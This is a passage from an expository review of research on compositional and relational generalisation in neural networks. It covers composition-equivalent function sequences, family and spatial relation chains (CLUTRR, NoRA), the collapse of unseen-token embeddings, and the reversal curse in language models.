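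An unseen combination lies outside the training distribution of a network trained on one language, but a meta-learning network trains on thousands of small languages, so a new small language comes from the same distribution as its training data. *From Frege to chatGPT* raises the objection that networks which succeed at compositional tests may not be generalising outside their training distribution, and so may not explain how people do it. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the 2023 network failed on rules that repeat a symbol more often than any training rule had, which fits this objection. However, people also come to such a test after years of practice with language, so comparing final scores doesn't show whether people or the network learned more from less experience.

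### New sequences that are old functions

In all these tests, a combination counts as new if its sequence of words or operations did not occur in training. Purva Pruthi, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that this is the wrong standard, because two different sequences can do exactly the same thing.

Take three functions on strings of letters. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, filter keeps only the vowels, and mode returns the most common letter (the alphabetically first one if there is a tie). There are six orders in which to apply them:

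| Order | banana | pepper |
|---|---|---|
| sort, filter, mode | a | e |
| filter, sort, mode | a | e |
| filter, mode, sort | a | e |
| sort, mode, filter | a | nothing |
| mode, sort, filter | a | nothing |
| mode, filter, sort | a | nothing |

Sorting never affects the result, which depends only on whether filter comes before mode. If it does, the sequence returns the most common vowel. If not, it returns the most common letter when that letter is a vowel, and otherwise nothing. So the six sequences compute only two different functions. A model that has seen the first two orders in training and gets the third right may only have learned to return the most common vowel.

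Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences composition equivalent over a set of inputs S if they give the same output for every input in S. The equivalence class of a sequence F is

$$[F]_S=\{F' : F'(x)=F(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\}$$

If A is the set of training sequences and B the set of test sequences, the degree of sharing is the proportion of test sequences that have an equivalent in training:

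$$\delta_{\text{equiv}}=\frac{|\{F_B\in B:\ [F_B]_S=[F_A]_S\ \text{for some}\ F_A\in A\}|}{|B|}$$

If the training set contains the first two rows of the table and the test set contains the third and fourth, the degree of sharing over all strings is 1/2.

Real sequences often give the same output for some inputs but not others, as the two groups in the table do for "banana" but not for "pepper". So Pruthi and colleagues ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random inputs, linked any two whose outputs matched at least 1% of the time, and treated each linked group as one class. By that standard, all six orders in the table belong to one class.

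The experiments use two data sets. The diverse one uses sort, filter, mode, shift, concatenate and union. Shift replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, concatenate joins two strings, and union lists the distinct letters of two strings in order of first appearance. The uniform data set uses six random letter substitutions, each a fixed table that turns every letter into a different one. Different chains of these substitutions almost never compute the same function, so almost every new sequence is also a new function.

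The main models were small Transformers with three layers, trained from scratch on 100,000 examples. The training examples for the direct models contained the function names, the input and the final output. Those for the step-by-step models also contained the output of each function in turn. Both kinds of model scored 90% to 100% on new strings when the function sequences were ones from training.

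When trained on a random 80% of the sequences in the uniform data, the direct models scored 0% on the remaining sequences at every length from two to six, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect. A larger, twelve-layer Transformer showed the same pattern.

The training data contain enough information for a model to score above zero on new combinations. Suppose a model has to apply substitution A and then D, and has seen only "A then C", "B then C" and "B then D". To find the answer for the letter x, it can look up the letter that "A then C" produces from x, then find the letter y from which "B then C" produces the same result. Since C never turns two different letters into one, B must turn y into whatever A turns x into. Applying "B then D" to y therefore gives the right answer. For chains of two substitutions, the training set had 24 of the 30 possible ordered pairs, so a route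 like this almost always exists, but the direct models didn't learn to use it.

Adding a seventh function that does nothing made the direct models nearly perfect on the same data. A do-nothing function can go in any of seven places in a sequence of six others without changing the result, so each combined function could now be written as seven different sequences, and a random split almost always put some of them into training. The models typically needed to see four or five of the seven to get the rest right. Test designers often use a do-nothing function to pad sequences to equal length, and that alone can raise a score from zero to nearly perfect.

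On the diverse data, the researchers kept the size of the test set fixed and changed only how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. For chains of six functions the direct models scored as follows:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

The result depends on how strictly equivalence is defined. In a separate run that varied the threshold, accuracy on test sequences with no equivalent in training was 4% when two sequences counted as equivalent if they agreed on 1% of inputs, and 84% when they had to agree on 95%. At the 95% threshold, a test sequence that agrees with a training sequence on 90% of inputs counts as unrelated, so the test set contains many near-copies of training sequences.

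The low threshold also sorts the 720 possible chains of six functions into only 14 classes, and chains in the same class tend to end with the same functions. Holding out a whole class may therefore remove certain endings from training, which would make the test harder for a second reason. The uniform data set, which was split at random, is better evidence that direct models fail on new functions.

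### Functions in unfamiliar positions

That second reason is what Pruthi and colleagues call a shift in module coverage, where a module is one of the functions. They measure how differently the functions are spread over the positions of a sequence in training and in the test:

$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_i)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_i)\big),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

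Here k is the length of the sequence and T_i is the function in position i. Suppose position 1 holds sort in 75% of training sequences and filter in the other 25%, and the test reverses these proportions. The divergence for that position is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.75) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.25), or about 0.55. It is zero if the proportions match, and infinite if a function appears in that position at test but never did in training. A companion measure, D_pair, compares how often each function directly follows every other function.

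To create a shift, the researchers favoured half of the functions at each position in training and the other half in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift, measured by D_pos, grew, for both step-by-step and direct models. Among step-by-step models, accuracy fell more for those with absolute positions than for those with relative positions, especially on the uniform data. Favouring some functions also reduces the number of different training sequences, so the researchers ran a control with equally few sequences but no shift. The control left the results on the uniform data almost unchanged, but on the diverse data coverage still had a smaller, significant effect.

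Step-by-step models also did well only near the sequence length they were trained on. On the diverse data they sometimes reached the right answer through wrong intermediate results, which means they had learned a shortcut from the equivalent sequences. On the uniform data, which has no such shortcut, the intermediate results were right whenever the answer was. Writing out the steps therefore solves the problem of new functions only if the training data included each function in roughly the positions where the test uses it.

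### Chains and sums

Redhardt and colleagues found that networks trained only on final answers can generalise to new combinations, which seems to contradict the zero scores on the uniform data. Equivalence can't explain the difference, because their definition of a compositional task requires every combination to be a different function. Their networks therefore also had to produce functions they had never seen.

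The tasks combine their parts in another way. Each module is a matrix of weights Θ, and a task picks a few modules, adds them up with coefficients z, and uses the sum inside a small network:

$$f(x)=\Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k\Theta_k x\Big)$$

Ω is a fixed output matrix, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the modules were the single numbers 2 and 3, with coefficients 0.5 and 1, their weighted sum would be 4, and an input of 1.5 would give 6 before the last step. The modules can be added in any order because none depends on another's result, whereas in a chain of letter substitutions each one acts on the output of the one before.

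Pruthi and colleagues' result that direct models fail on new functions therefore holds for chains like theirs, but not for every kind of composition. The reason Csordás and colleagues gave for sharing weights between layers is a plausible explanation for the failure on chains. A direct model has to apply each substitution at whatever depth its turn comes, and an ordinary Transformer would have to learn the substitution separately at each depth. This is a conjecture, since neither study ran the other's task and Pruthi and colleagues did not test shared weights.

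The two studies also score answers differently. Redhardt and colleagues mostly report R², which gives partial credit for close answers, while a chain of substitutions scores zero unless every letter is right. This probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because their networks also got about 92% of new combinations right on a second task with discrete answers, choosing the best move in a grid world under a new mix of preferences.

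Most of these experiments used fully connected networks, but a four-layer Transformer reached the same level on the matrix task with fewer training combinations. Coverage mattered here too. The networks needed connected support, and they did noticeably worse when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common.

This may explain why making models bigger sometimes doesn't help. In *COGITAO* (2025), Transformers with 1, 5 and 25 million parameters did about equally well on new combinations of operations in visual puzzles. The larger Transformer did no better on COGS either. Those experiments changed the size of the model but not the variety of the training data. Redhardt and colleagues found that size helps when the data are sufficient. Variety of data seems to matter more than quantity, as *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also found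 for images.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, test models on sequences made by adding two repeating patterns and keeping the last digit of each sum. For instance, adding 1, 2, 3 repeated to 1, 2 repeated gives 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5, which then repeats. In one test, the models had seen both periods in training but never together. Transformers fitted the training data but did much worse on these new pairs. More data or a larger model improved results on them, but helped only slightly when the periods themselves lay outside the training range. This agrees with the finding that scale can help models handle new combinations of familiar parts.

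Liu and colleagues also prove that a common relative position encoding can't express such rules on its own. They present this as a limit on Transformers, but the proof leaves out the feed-forward layers, so it doesn't apply to the whole network.

### From small models to Llama and Gemma

With small models, an experimenter can change one thing and measure the effect. The rise from 0.4% to 78.2% came from moving sequences between the training set and the test set, with no change to the model. Tests of released systems cannot isolate a cause as cleanly. But language models learn from vast amounts of text and code, which might give them the general skill that a small model trained only on letter strings lacks.

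Pruthi and colleagues checked this with two pretrained models. They fine-tuned Gemma 3-1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, by continuing its training on chains of the six string functions. Like the small models, it was highly accurate on test sequences that had equivalents in the fine-tuning data and did poorly on those that had none. What Gemma had learned about strings in pretraining was not enough to make up for the missing equivalents.

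They also fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench. This coding benchmark contains several correct programs for each problem, so programs that look quite different compute the same function. They chose nine problems with six programs each, then made three fine-tuning datasets of the same total size. The datasets included four of the six programs for zero, five and all nine problems, respectively.

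Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other solutions to the same problem, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the gain did not depend on recognising the names. Accuracy also improved on a few problems with no other solutions in the data, perhaps because the data contained similar functions under other names.

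This test is less controlled than the ones on small models. The programs for one problem sometimes use different libraries and are built quite differently, so the researchers couldn't hold length, order or coverage constant. They also had to assume that Llama had not practised predicting program outputs in pretraining, and they cited its score before fine-tuning as support. For these reasons they don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gain.

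The two tests show that pretraining on this scale doesn't remove the effect, but both models are small by the standards of 2026. The results may not apply to much larger systems that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Among the small models, writing out the steps raised scores from 0% to near perfect, and it failed mainly when the lengths or positions of the functions were unfamiliar.

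## Chains of relations given in the input

In many tests of relational reasoning, the input contains every fact needed to answer, so missing facts can't explain a wrong answer. The model has to learn the rules for combining facts during training and then apply them to people or places it hasn't seen before.

### A family chain and a spatial chain

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) introduced the most widely used test of this kind. A model reads a short story about a family and names the relationship between two characters, which the story doesn't state. In one story, Brett is Frank's father, Boyd is Frank's brother and Jim is Boyd's son, and the model has to work out how Jim is related to Brett. Boyd is Brett's child because a child's sibling is also a child, and Jim is Brett's grandson because a child's child is a grandchild. *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022)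 lists both rules for CLUTRR.

Longer chains require applying the same rules more times, but the number of possible chains grows quickly with length. CLUTRR has 20 kinds of chain with one fact, 58 with two and 236 with three. A model could memorise the answers to all of these, but not to every chain of ten facts. Researchers therefore train on short chains and test on long ones to see whether a model has learned the rules and can keep applying them, or has only memorised whole chains.

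The training data must include every two-fact chain, because these chains teach the rules. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), a small Transformer trained only on neighbouring pairs in an ordering learned to match pairs but could not compare items further apart.

Spatial chains are harder because a single chain may not determine the answer. RCC-8, a standard scheme, has eight relations between two regions. The regions can be apart, touch at the edge, partly overlap or be equal, or either one can lie inside the other, with or without touching its edge. If a park borders a town, and the town partly overlaps a flood zone, then part of the flood zone lies in the town and therefore outside the park. So the flood zone can't equal the park or lie inside it, which rules out three relations and leaves five possible.

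Now suppose that the park also contains a pond, and the pond partly overlaps the flood zone. The park must then include some area inside the flood zone and some outside it. So either the park and the flood zone partly overlap, or the flood zone lies inside the park. Only partial overlap fits both chains. To solve such a problem, a model has to work out the set of relations that each chain allows and then find what the sets have in common.

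### Reading the story and following the chain

Sinha and colleagues built CLUTRR with a program that generates family trees and chooses chains of facts from them. Crowd workers turned short chains into 6,016 English passages, and the program joined these passages into longer stories. The researchers trained models on chains of two and three facts, or two to four, and tested them on chains of up to ten. The test stories also used wording that didn't appear in the training stories.

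A graph attention network received the facts directly as a graph, with people as points and relationships as labelled links. It scored 100% when training and test both used chains of two and three facts. The best model that read the stories combined BERT, a Transformer pretrained on text, with a recurrent network, and scored 67%. BERT alone scored 37%. Every model got worse as the chains grew longer.

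Much of the gap between the graph network and the text models came from the text models' difficulty with unfamiliar wording. When the test stories reused the wording of the training stories, the text models were competitive with the graph network, even on new chains. Adding facts that formed a second, longer route between the two people cut the graph network's accuracy from 100% to 24%, but training on such stories brought it back to 98%.

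People also found the task difficult. Crowd workers with limited time scored above 70% on chains of up to three facts and 40% to 50% on longer ones, while trained annotators with unlimited time answered every question correctly.

*PBEBench* (2025) tested a range of open language models on CLUTRR and found that those that write out their reasoning do better than those that don't. OpenAI's gpt-oss models did best at medium reasoning effort. At higher settings, they more often failed to finish their reasoning and gave no answer. These missing answers lowered their scores but don't show that they had the rules wrong.

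### A network that tracks possibilities

Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, compared models that receive the facts directly and so have no story to read. After training on chains of two to four facts, the models had the following accuracy on longer chains:

| Facts in the chain | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
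| Epistemic graph network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| R5 (learns explicit rules) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Edge Transformer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Graph attention network | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The Edge Transformer changes attention to work on a vector for each pair of entities. For example, it updates the vector for Brett and Jim from the vectors for Brett and Boyd and for Boyd and Jim. This matches the way relations combine, and the model lost only seven points between chains of five and ten facts. A Transformer with a suitable inductive bias can therefore handle these chains, but the result is little evidence about an ordinary one.

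The epistemic graph network is Khalid and Schockaert's own design. It gives each entity a list of probabilities, one for each way in which that entity might be related to the starting entity. The network learns its own set of basic relations for this purpose. If f holds the probabilities for one entity and r those for the fact that links it to the next, the next entity receives

$$\phi(f,r)=\sum_i\sum_j f_i\,r_j\,a_{ij}$$

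where a_ij is a learned list of probabilities for the result of following relation i by relation j. When several paths reach the same entity, the network multiplies their lists entry by entry, or takes the smallest value for each entry, and rescales the result so that it adds up to one.

Suppose the basic relations were the eight spatial ones. The path through the town would give five possible relations to the flood zone a probability of 1/5 each, and the path through the pond would give three a probability of 1/3 each. Only partial overlap has a probability above zero on both paths. Multiplying its two probabilities gives 1/15, which rescaling turns into 1.

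The order in which a network combines facts also matters. A chain might run from a person to their father, his father, that man's brother, the brother's daughter, her brother and finally his mother. Working from the start, a network soon reaches the grandfather's brother's daughter, a relative who may never have appeared in training. Working from the other end avoids her, because the mother is the wife of the grandfather's brother, which makes her the father's aunt and the person's great-aunt. The network therefore works from both ends and combines the results in the middle.

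Khalid and Schockaert tested which parts of the design matter. Accuracy on ten-fact family chains fell from 0.99 to 0.82 when the network ran from only one end, and to 0.30 when its lists no longer had to be probabilities. On their hardest spatial problems, with three paths of nine facts each, the full network scored 0.80 and the version without the probability requirement scored 0.21, where guessing would score 0.125. Edge Transformers also did well on spatial problems with several paths but fell behind on the hardest ones. R5 can't solve problems with several paths, because it bases each answer on one path.

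These comparisons favour a network that imitates a known method for solving this type of problem. They show how much the right structure can help, but a designer has to know the method in advance to build it in.

### Language models and several paths

Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, gave the spatial problems to language models. They put the full table of composition rules in the prompt, so the models didn't have to learn them. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, did well on long chains with one path, but its accuracy fell steeply when it had to combine several paths.

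| Paths of nine facts each | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Relations between time intervals | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from about 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop from one path to three is much larger. Smaller open models that also wrote out their reasoning listed fewer and fewer of the available paths as the number of paths grew, even though they had room to write more.

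Khalid and colleagues also fine-tuned open models on thousands of small problems. These models learned the shortcut that if every fact on a path except one is "equal to", the answer is that one relation. With two paths of nine facts, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was right every time the answer was "equal" and never when the answer was that the first region lies inside the second without touching its edge. The shortcut is valid, and the model applied it to chains much longer than any in training, but it didn't learn the rest of the table.

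### Facts that lie off the path

Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) object in *When No Paths Lead to Rome* that tests like CLUTRR reduce reasoning to following one path between two people. Some of the most successful models build in this assumption, so their high scores on CLUTRR may reflect a match between the test and the model's design. Even the spatial problems mostly consist of following paths and comparing the results.

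Their own test, NoRA, includes problems that path-following can't solve. Suppose John is Mary's child, John lives in Rome, and John and Eve are schoolmates. The task is to find where Mary lives. The path from Mary through John to Rome isn't enough, because an adult John might live far from his mother. The rules of NoRA's world say that schoolmates are underage and that underage children live with their parents. So Mary lives in Rome, but working this out requires knowing that John and Eve are schoolmates, and Eve isn't on any path between Mary and Rome.

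NoRA measures difficulty in four ways. Reasoning depth is the number of rule applications. Reasoning width measures ambiguity, which comes from facts such as "Bob lives in Paris or Rome". Backtrack load is the number of inference steps divided by the number of entities involved. Following a path takes one step fewer than the number of entities, so a load above 1 means the reasoning has to revisit entities. The off-path edge count is the number of facts in the derivation that lie on no path between the two entities, which is one in Mary's case.

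The training stories stay below a limit on each measure, and each test set goes beyond one limit. For example, training stories have at most two off-path facts, while one test set has three or more. A model scores only if it names exactly the right set of relations:

| Model | Within training limits | Deeper | More ambiguous | More backtracking | More off-path facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer | 90.0% | 49.3% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 3.7% |
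| Relation-aware Transformer | 90.0% | 67.6% | 66.8% | 54.0% | 2.8% |
| Epistemic graph network | 52.0% | 60.4% | 49.1% | 15.6% | 0.9% |
| NBFNet (graph network) | 57.6% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 15.3% | 0.9% |

The relation-aware Transformer adds information about the relation between two tokens to ordinary attention. Within the training limits, both Transformers did much better than the graph networks, probably because the graph networks' path-based design doesn't suit these stories. But every model failed on the last test set.

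The good scores on ambiguous stories are weaker evidence than they look, because models could solve most of those problems with shortcuts. When Das and colleagues trained and tested without ambiguous facts, no model scored above 11% on either the backtracking or the off-path test.

Scores on deeper problems don't show that models handle long derivations well, because a deep problem in a randomly generated story tends to be easy in other ways. With backtracking and ambiguity held constant, the score of the better version of the Edge Transformer fell from above 80% at depth four to between about 20% and 60% at depth six.

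Models might also fail because the training stories lacked something the test required. A second version of NoRA addresses this by joining training problems to build every test problem, and the models still failed on off-path facts. Most also struggled with off-path facts about genes, drugs and diseases, though the epistemic graph network beat the Edge Transformer on these.

Das and colleagues also tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on stories without ambiguity, with all the rules in the prompt. o3 was nearly perfect when no off-path facts were necessary. When three were necessary, its accuracy dropped sharply, and it solved none of the problems at depth seven. o4-mini did slightly worse. Both models date from 2025, so these results can't show how the much stronger systems of late 2026 would do.

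### Small graphs that still defeat Transformers

*Project Auto-World* (2026) tested whether the failures depend on large or complicated stories. Language models wrote programs that generate family graphs of at most eight entities. The researchers repeatedly kept the programs whose graphs an Edge Transformer most often got wrong and had the language models improve on them. They also asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for programs directly.

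All the programs used NoRA's rules, so a model that had learned the rules should have handled graphs from any of them. Edge Transformers trained on graphs from one of Claude's programs scored 92% to 99% on new graphs from the same program, but 1% to 59% on graphs from Claude's other programs.

Varied training data helped a lot. The researchers trained one Edge Transformer on a mixture of 13 sources, then ran a new search against it to produce further training graphs. A model trained on those graphs scored 86% to 87% on the graphs from earlier searches, compared with 50% to 68% for models trained on those searches' own graphs. A coding agent that could run experiments and revise its own program found still harder graphs. The improved model scored 57% on these, and no other model scored above 15%.

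Depth, backtracking and off-path facts only partly explained how hard a graph was. In one graph with five entities, the model had to infer that someone was female before it could conclude that another person was a grandfather. The off-path count for this problem is zero because it includes only facts stated in the input. Every model checked on this graph answered incorrectly.

Language models in 2026 had a related weakness. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) found that the number of relations a model has to combine at once predicts errors better than input size does. On visual-style pattern puzzles, the models were nearly perfect when a rule involved few relations, but accuracy fell sharply when a rule combined many. Part of this drop may come from the test conditions, since the tests were multiple-choice and fairly artificial, and some answers were invalid because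 the models reached a length limit.

### Symbols the model has never seen

These tests describe new people, but usually with names or placeholders that appeared in training. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) tested names that were new to the model. Each problem lists rules such as "if A then B" and facts such as "A", and the model must decide whether B is true. The researchers trained ten-layer models to apply each rule in turn and write down every new fact. The training symbols came from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 tokens, and another 100 tokens appeared only in the tests.

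All versions did well on new problems with familiar symbols. The standard Transformer failed when even one symbol was unseen. In one problem, the fact was "enchanting" and the rule was "if enchanting then U", where U was the unseen symbol. The model wrote the rule as "if enchanting then perfect", because training had taught it never to write an unseen token. It then derived several irrelevant facts and wrongly answered that U was false.

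Boix-Adserà and colleagues had already found that Transformers have trouble copying unseen symbols. Lazić and colleagues found another cause of this trouble in the vectors that a model stores for its tokens. The model chooses the next token by comparing its final vector with the stored vector of every token in its vocabulary. Training moves the vectors of correct tokens into useful positions, but does not do this for tokens that are never correct. Weight decay, a routine step that slightly shrinks all weights, also shrinks the differences between the vectors of these tokens.

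For two unseen tokens i and j with stored vectors W_i and W_j, Lazić and colleagues proved that

$$\|W_j^{(t+1)}-W_i^{(t+1)}\|\le(1-\lambda\eta_t+\eta_t r^2p_t)\,\|W_j^{(t)}-W_i^{(t)}\|$$

Here t is the training step, λ is the strength of weight decay, η is the learning rate, r is the maximum length of the model's final vector, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token. Once the model has learned that unseen tokens are never the answer, p is tiny. The factor in brackets is then below one, so the distance shrinks at every step. If it shrinks by 0.01% a step, less than 1% of it remains after 50,000 steps, which is how long the researchers trained their models.

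The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a more complicated method. The vectors still collapsed, even without weight decay. The models used the same stored vectors to read their input, so two unseen symbols had almost identical representations, and "if U1 then U2" was hard to distinguish from "if U2 then U1".

Lazić and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Copying.** Extra attention heads passed the input tokens' vectors directly to the output. With these heads and 9,600 training symbols, the model kept handling one unseen symbol well to the end of training. It failed when every symbol was unseen, however many symbols it had trained on.
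- **Freezing.** Keeping the stored vectors at their random starting values let models with and without copying heads generalise to problems made entirely of unseen symbols. Those with copying heads were more accurate or needed fewer training symbols.
- **Resetting.** Giving all tokens new random vectors every 100 steps also worked, if the model had copying heads or enough training symbols. If the resetting stopped after 10,000 steps, only the models with copying heads kept the ability.

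Small models trained on ordinary web text predicted that text considerably worse with frozen vectors. The copying heads slightly improved prediction, so they are the easier change to adopt in a general language model.

Google's open Gemma 3 models show signs of the same collapse. Their vocabulary includes 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity between these tokens' vectors was 0.78 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it was 0.24, compared with 0.01. Lazić and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems. It reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps when the symbols were letters or adjectives, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were the unused tokens.

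Most new names in real text are new sequences of familiar tokens, so their vectors don't collapse, but these names cause other errors. In a smaller experiment with invented words, models handled new names of familiar length but did worse on names one token longer than any in training, and often cut off the extra token.

### Items whose partners change

The logic problems also test context-sensitive association, because the program draws new rules for every problem. "Enchanting" may lead to "perfect" in one problem and to "silly" in the next. Since the program picks symbols at random, no pairing is much more common than any other in training, and a model that relied on past pairings would gain nothing. The high scores on familiar symbols therefore show that the models followed the context. With an unseen symbol, the standard Transformer failed to do so and replaced the partner given in the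 rule with a familiar token.

In this experiment, the context never conflicts with a learned habit, because training doesn't favour any partner for a symbol. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026) studies such conflicts in next-word prediction. Suppose a word comes before X in 900 of 1,000 sentences, but before Y in all three sentences from one rare context. Counting every sentence favours X, while counting only those from the rare context favours Y. Adaptive partial pooling combines the two, giving the current context more weight the more often the learner has seen it.

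The paper concludes that Transformers make this compromise. They favour the more frequent pairing in contexts they have rarely seen, and shift towards the local one as a context becomes familiar. With enough training and capacity, a network may come to rely on the rare context alone. So a model that wrongly predicts the usual partner may still be able to represent the exception, and may only have seen too little of the context.

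## Facts learned into the weights and then combined

A language model answers most questions from facts stored in its weights during training. The family stories and spatial chains put every fact in the input, but a question such as "When was Barack Obama's wife born?" doesn't include the facts needed to answer it. The model has to recall that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, then combine the two facts. Transformers that state each fact correctly often can't combine them, and sometimes can't even infer the reverse of a single fact.

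### Facts that work in one direction only

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern across 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent from each of those pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time.

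Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, so this test can't isolate the cause. Berglund and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They reworded each fact 30 times, always in the same order, then asked about it in both orders.

| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
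|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. When the question reversed the order, GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models, more data and extra facts shown in both orders made no difference.

GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact given in its prompt, so it has the rule that if A is B, then B is A. The failure occurs with facts learned into the weights. Training teaches a model to predict each word from the words before it, so the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne trains the model to produce the name from the composition, but not the reverse.

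Changing what the model predicts during training helps a great deal. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that models did far better on reversed facts when trained on every text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, got about 80% of reversed facts right, while Meta's Llama got 0%. The paper's new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

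### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, object that such fixes avoid the problem, because the model still stores the two directions as separate facts. They think the cause is a failure of binding, meaning that the network doesn't connect what it has learned about a person as the subject of a sentence with what it has learned about the same person as the object.

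The first experiment tested whether an ordinary Transformer can learn reversal at all. The data had six pairs of opposite relations, such as "wife" and "husband". Training included every fact in both directions for one group of entities, but only one direction for a second group, and the test asked for the missing direction. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank the model gives the right answer, so a right answer ranked second scores 1/2.

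In the first version, each entity was a single token with its own vector, so the model never had to read or produce a multi-token name. Standard Transformers with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. These are the best scores from any point in training, so they slightly overstate performance. In the second version, each entity had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. Standard Transformers then got 0.0% right at every depth. The Transformer can therefore learn the rule, but it fails when it has to work with multi-token names.

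Wang and Sun propose two causes, one of which is inconsistency. When a model reads "Mary Stone's husband is", its lower layers combine the tokens "Mary" and "Stone" into a vector for Mary Stone. When it completes "Tom Smith's wife is", its upper layers build a state that leads to the words "Mary Stone". Training doesn't force these two representations to match, so what the model learns about Mary Stone as an answer doesn't carry over to prompts that mention her.

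The other cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs another with a similar name. Suppose a layer builds the vector a for one entity by adding up columns of weights, and α lists how strongly each unit responds to that entity's name. Let b and β be the same for a second entity. If both names occur in one training step of size η, the change in a is

$$\Delta a=-\eta\|\alpha\|^2\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta(\alpha\cdot\beta)\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

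where L is the error that training reduces. The first term moves a in the direction that it needs to go. The second moves it in the direction that b needs to go. If "Tom Smith" activates units 1 and 2 and "Tom Jones" activates units 2 and 3, then α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), so ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1. For every two parts of its own correction, Tom Smith's vector receives one part of Tom Jones's.

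To test the first idea, Wang and Sun changed what the model predicts. It had to predict the vector that its own lower layers produce when they read "Mary Stone", rather than the name's tokens, and to bring its prediction closer to that vector than to those of other entities. This design follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It overcame the reversal curse without any reversed text, but it got worse with depth. In the table, reading layers turn names into vectors, and reasoning layers work on those vectors.

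| Reasoning layers per reading layer | 1 reading layer | 2 reading layers | 3 reading layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

The fall with depth fits the entanglement idea, since every extra layer adds interference. Sharing each name token among 20 entities instead of 10 pushed some deep models' scores close to zero. Widening the network helped only a little. Replacing the last reading layer with a memory layer, which in effect gives each name its own vector, helped much more, although the wider network had almost as many parameters. An ordinary Transformer with a memory layer still failed, so inconsistency seems to be the bigger obstacle.

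These results show that removing the two problems is enough to get reversal in small models with artificial names, but not that GPT-4 failed for the same reasons. A person also has to specify where in the network the entities' vectors form. The memory layer assumes that each name belongs to a different entity, so it would hinder learning if "Mary Stone" and "Mrs Smith" were the same woman.

Reversing learned facts matters for reasoning as well as recall. From "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", a model can store the conclusion "Z equals 8" only if it can get from the sum back to Z. Wang and Sun's design scored 0.718 on such single steps, while standard Transformers failed. On larger problems with 400 to 6,500 facts, it beat OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts. That comparison used only 20 problems of each size, and both of those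 models date from 2025.

### Joining two stored facts

Finding the birth year of Barack's wife is a two-hop question, because the second look-up uses the answer to the first. A single attention layer of bounded size can't do this for long lists in a prompt, but Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer models, which were deep enough, in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*.

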